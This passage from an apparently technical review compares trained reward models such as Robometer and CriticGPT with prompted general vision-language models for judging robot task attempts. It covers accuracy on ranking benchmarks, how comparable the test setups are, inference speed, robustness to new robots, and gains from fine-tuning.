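| VLP | 97.4% | Segments from two clusters of recordings |
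| Robometer | 82.5% | Real attempts of different quality |

CriticGPT's two scores differ by almost 30 percentage points only because they were measured on different pairs. Its 70.6% on close pairs may be the fairer figure to compare with the scores of prompted models, many of which were measured on behaviour from agents in training. The close pairs still came from a different set of agents, however.

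The test tasks for CriticGPT and VLP were also "unseen" only in a narrow sense, because the tasks were new but the simulator and robot were the same as in training. CriticGPT's test labels came from the same kind of script as its training labels, so it had thousands of examples of how that script ranks attempts, whereas a prompted model usually has only the goal sentence. Accuracy figures for PGPG and VOTP would be even harder to compare, because both methods start with demonstrations or labels from the test task.

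In the Robometer paper, Liang and colleagues compared Robometer with GPT-5-mini on the same pairs of attempts, giving GPT-5-mini a version of RL-VLM-F's prompt. GPT-5-mini agreed with the known ranking on 55.5% of pairs, and Robometer agreed on 82.5%. On pairs from different tasks, the scores were 65.1% and 97.6%. Robometer had an advantage because it received eight frames from each attempt, while GPT-5-mini received only the last frame. GPT-5-mini could also answer that there was no difference, which presumably counted as an error.

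### Trained judges or general models

A general model needs no robot recordings, and a user can change the goal by editing one sentence. It also improves with each release at no cost to the robotics team. The published comparisons mostly use small or older general models, so they probably understate how well current ones perform.

Some older models without special training came close to the trained judges. *RoboReward* tested 22 models on recordings of real robots and found that its own trained judge, with 8 billion parameters, was the most accurate. But Liang and colleagues list an average error on that benchmark's five-point scale of 0.67 for this judge and 0.69 for GPT-5-mini, which had no special training. A version of Robometer trained on the same data as the RoboReward judge had an error of 0.75. Liang and colleagues attribute the larger models' good results to the coarse scale and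 the use of only the final frame. If they are right, training matters more when a judge has to follow an attempt from moment to moment.

Trained judges also benefit from better general models, because Robometer and the Large Reward Models both started from Qwen3-VL and could be retrained from a successor. Robometer's training took about two days on four data-centre GPUs, but collecting and cleaning the recordings is harder to repeat.

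Trained judges are usually faster per query because they are small and can answer with a single number. The Large Reward Models' progress judge took 0.36 seconds on one graphics card, compared with a reported five seconds for Gemini 1.5 Pro. But the untrained Qwen3-VL took only 0.41 seconds with the same prompt, and the trained comparison judge took seven seconds because it wrote out its reasoning first. The speed therefore comes from small size and short answers, while training makes such a small model accurate enough to use.

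General models and trained judges can both fail on unfamiliar robots and scenes. *RoboReward* found that the accuracy of general models varied widely between robots and settings. Trained judges were more stable in RoboRMBench when the instruction was reworded, but their errors depend on which failures their training data contained. Luu and colleagues chose not to use a large trained judge in PGPG partly because it may generalise poorly to a new task. Liang and colleagues warn that Robometer may miss rare failures and cannot detect a weak grip until the object visibly slips.

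Further training can close some of these gaps. On RoboFAC, a collection of 11,000 robot successes and failures, Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.80 after training on that data, while Qwen3-VL reached only 0.10 with the same training. Training only a small set of added weights, which needs just one GPU, improved Robometer's score almost as much. A laboratory that has recorded its own robot's failures can therefore adapt a published judge with little hardware.
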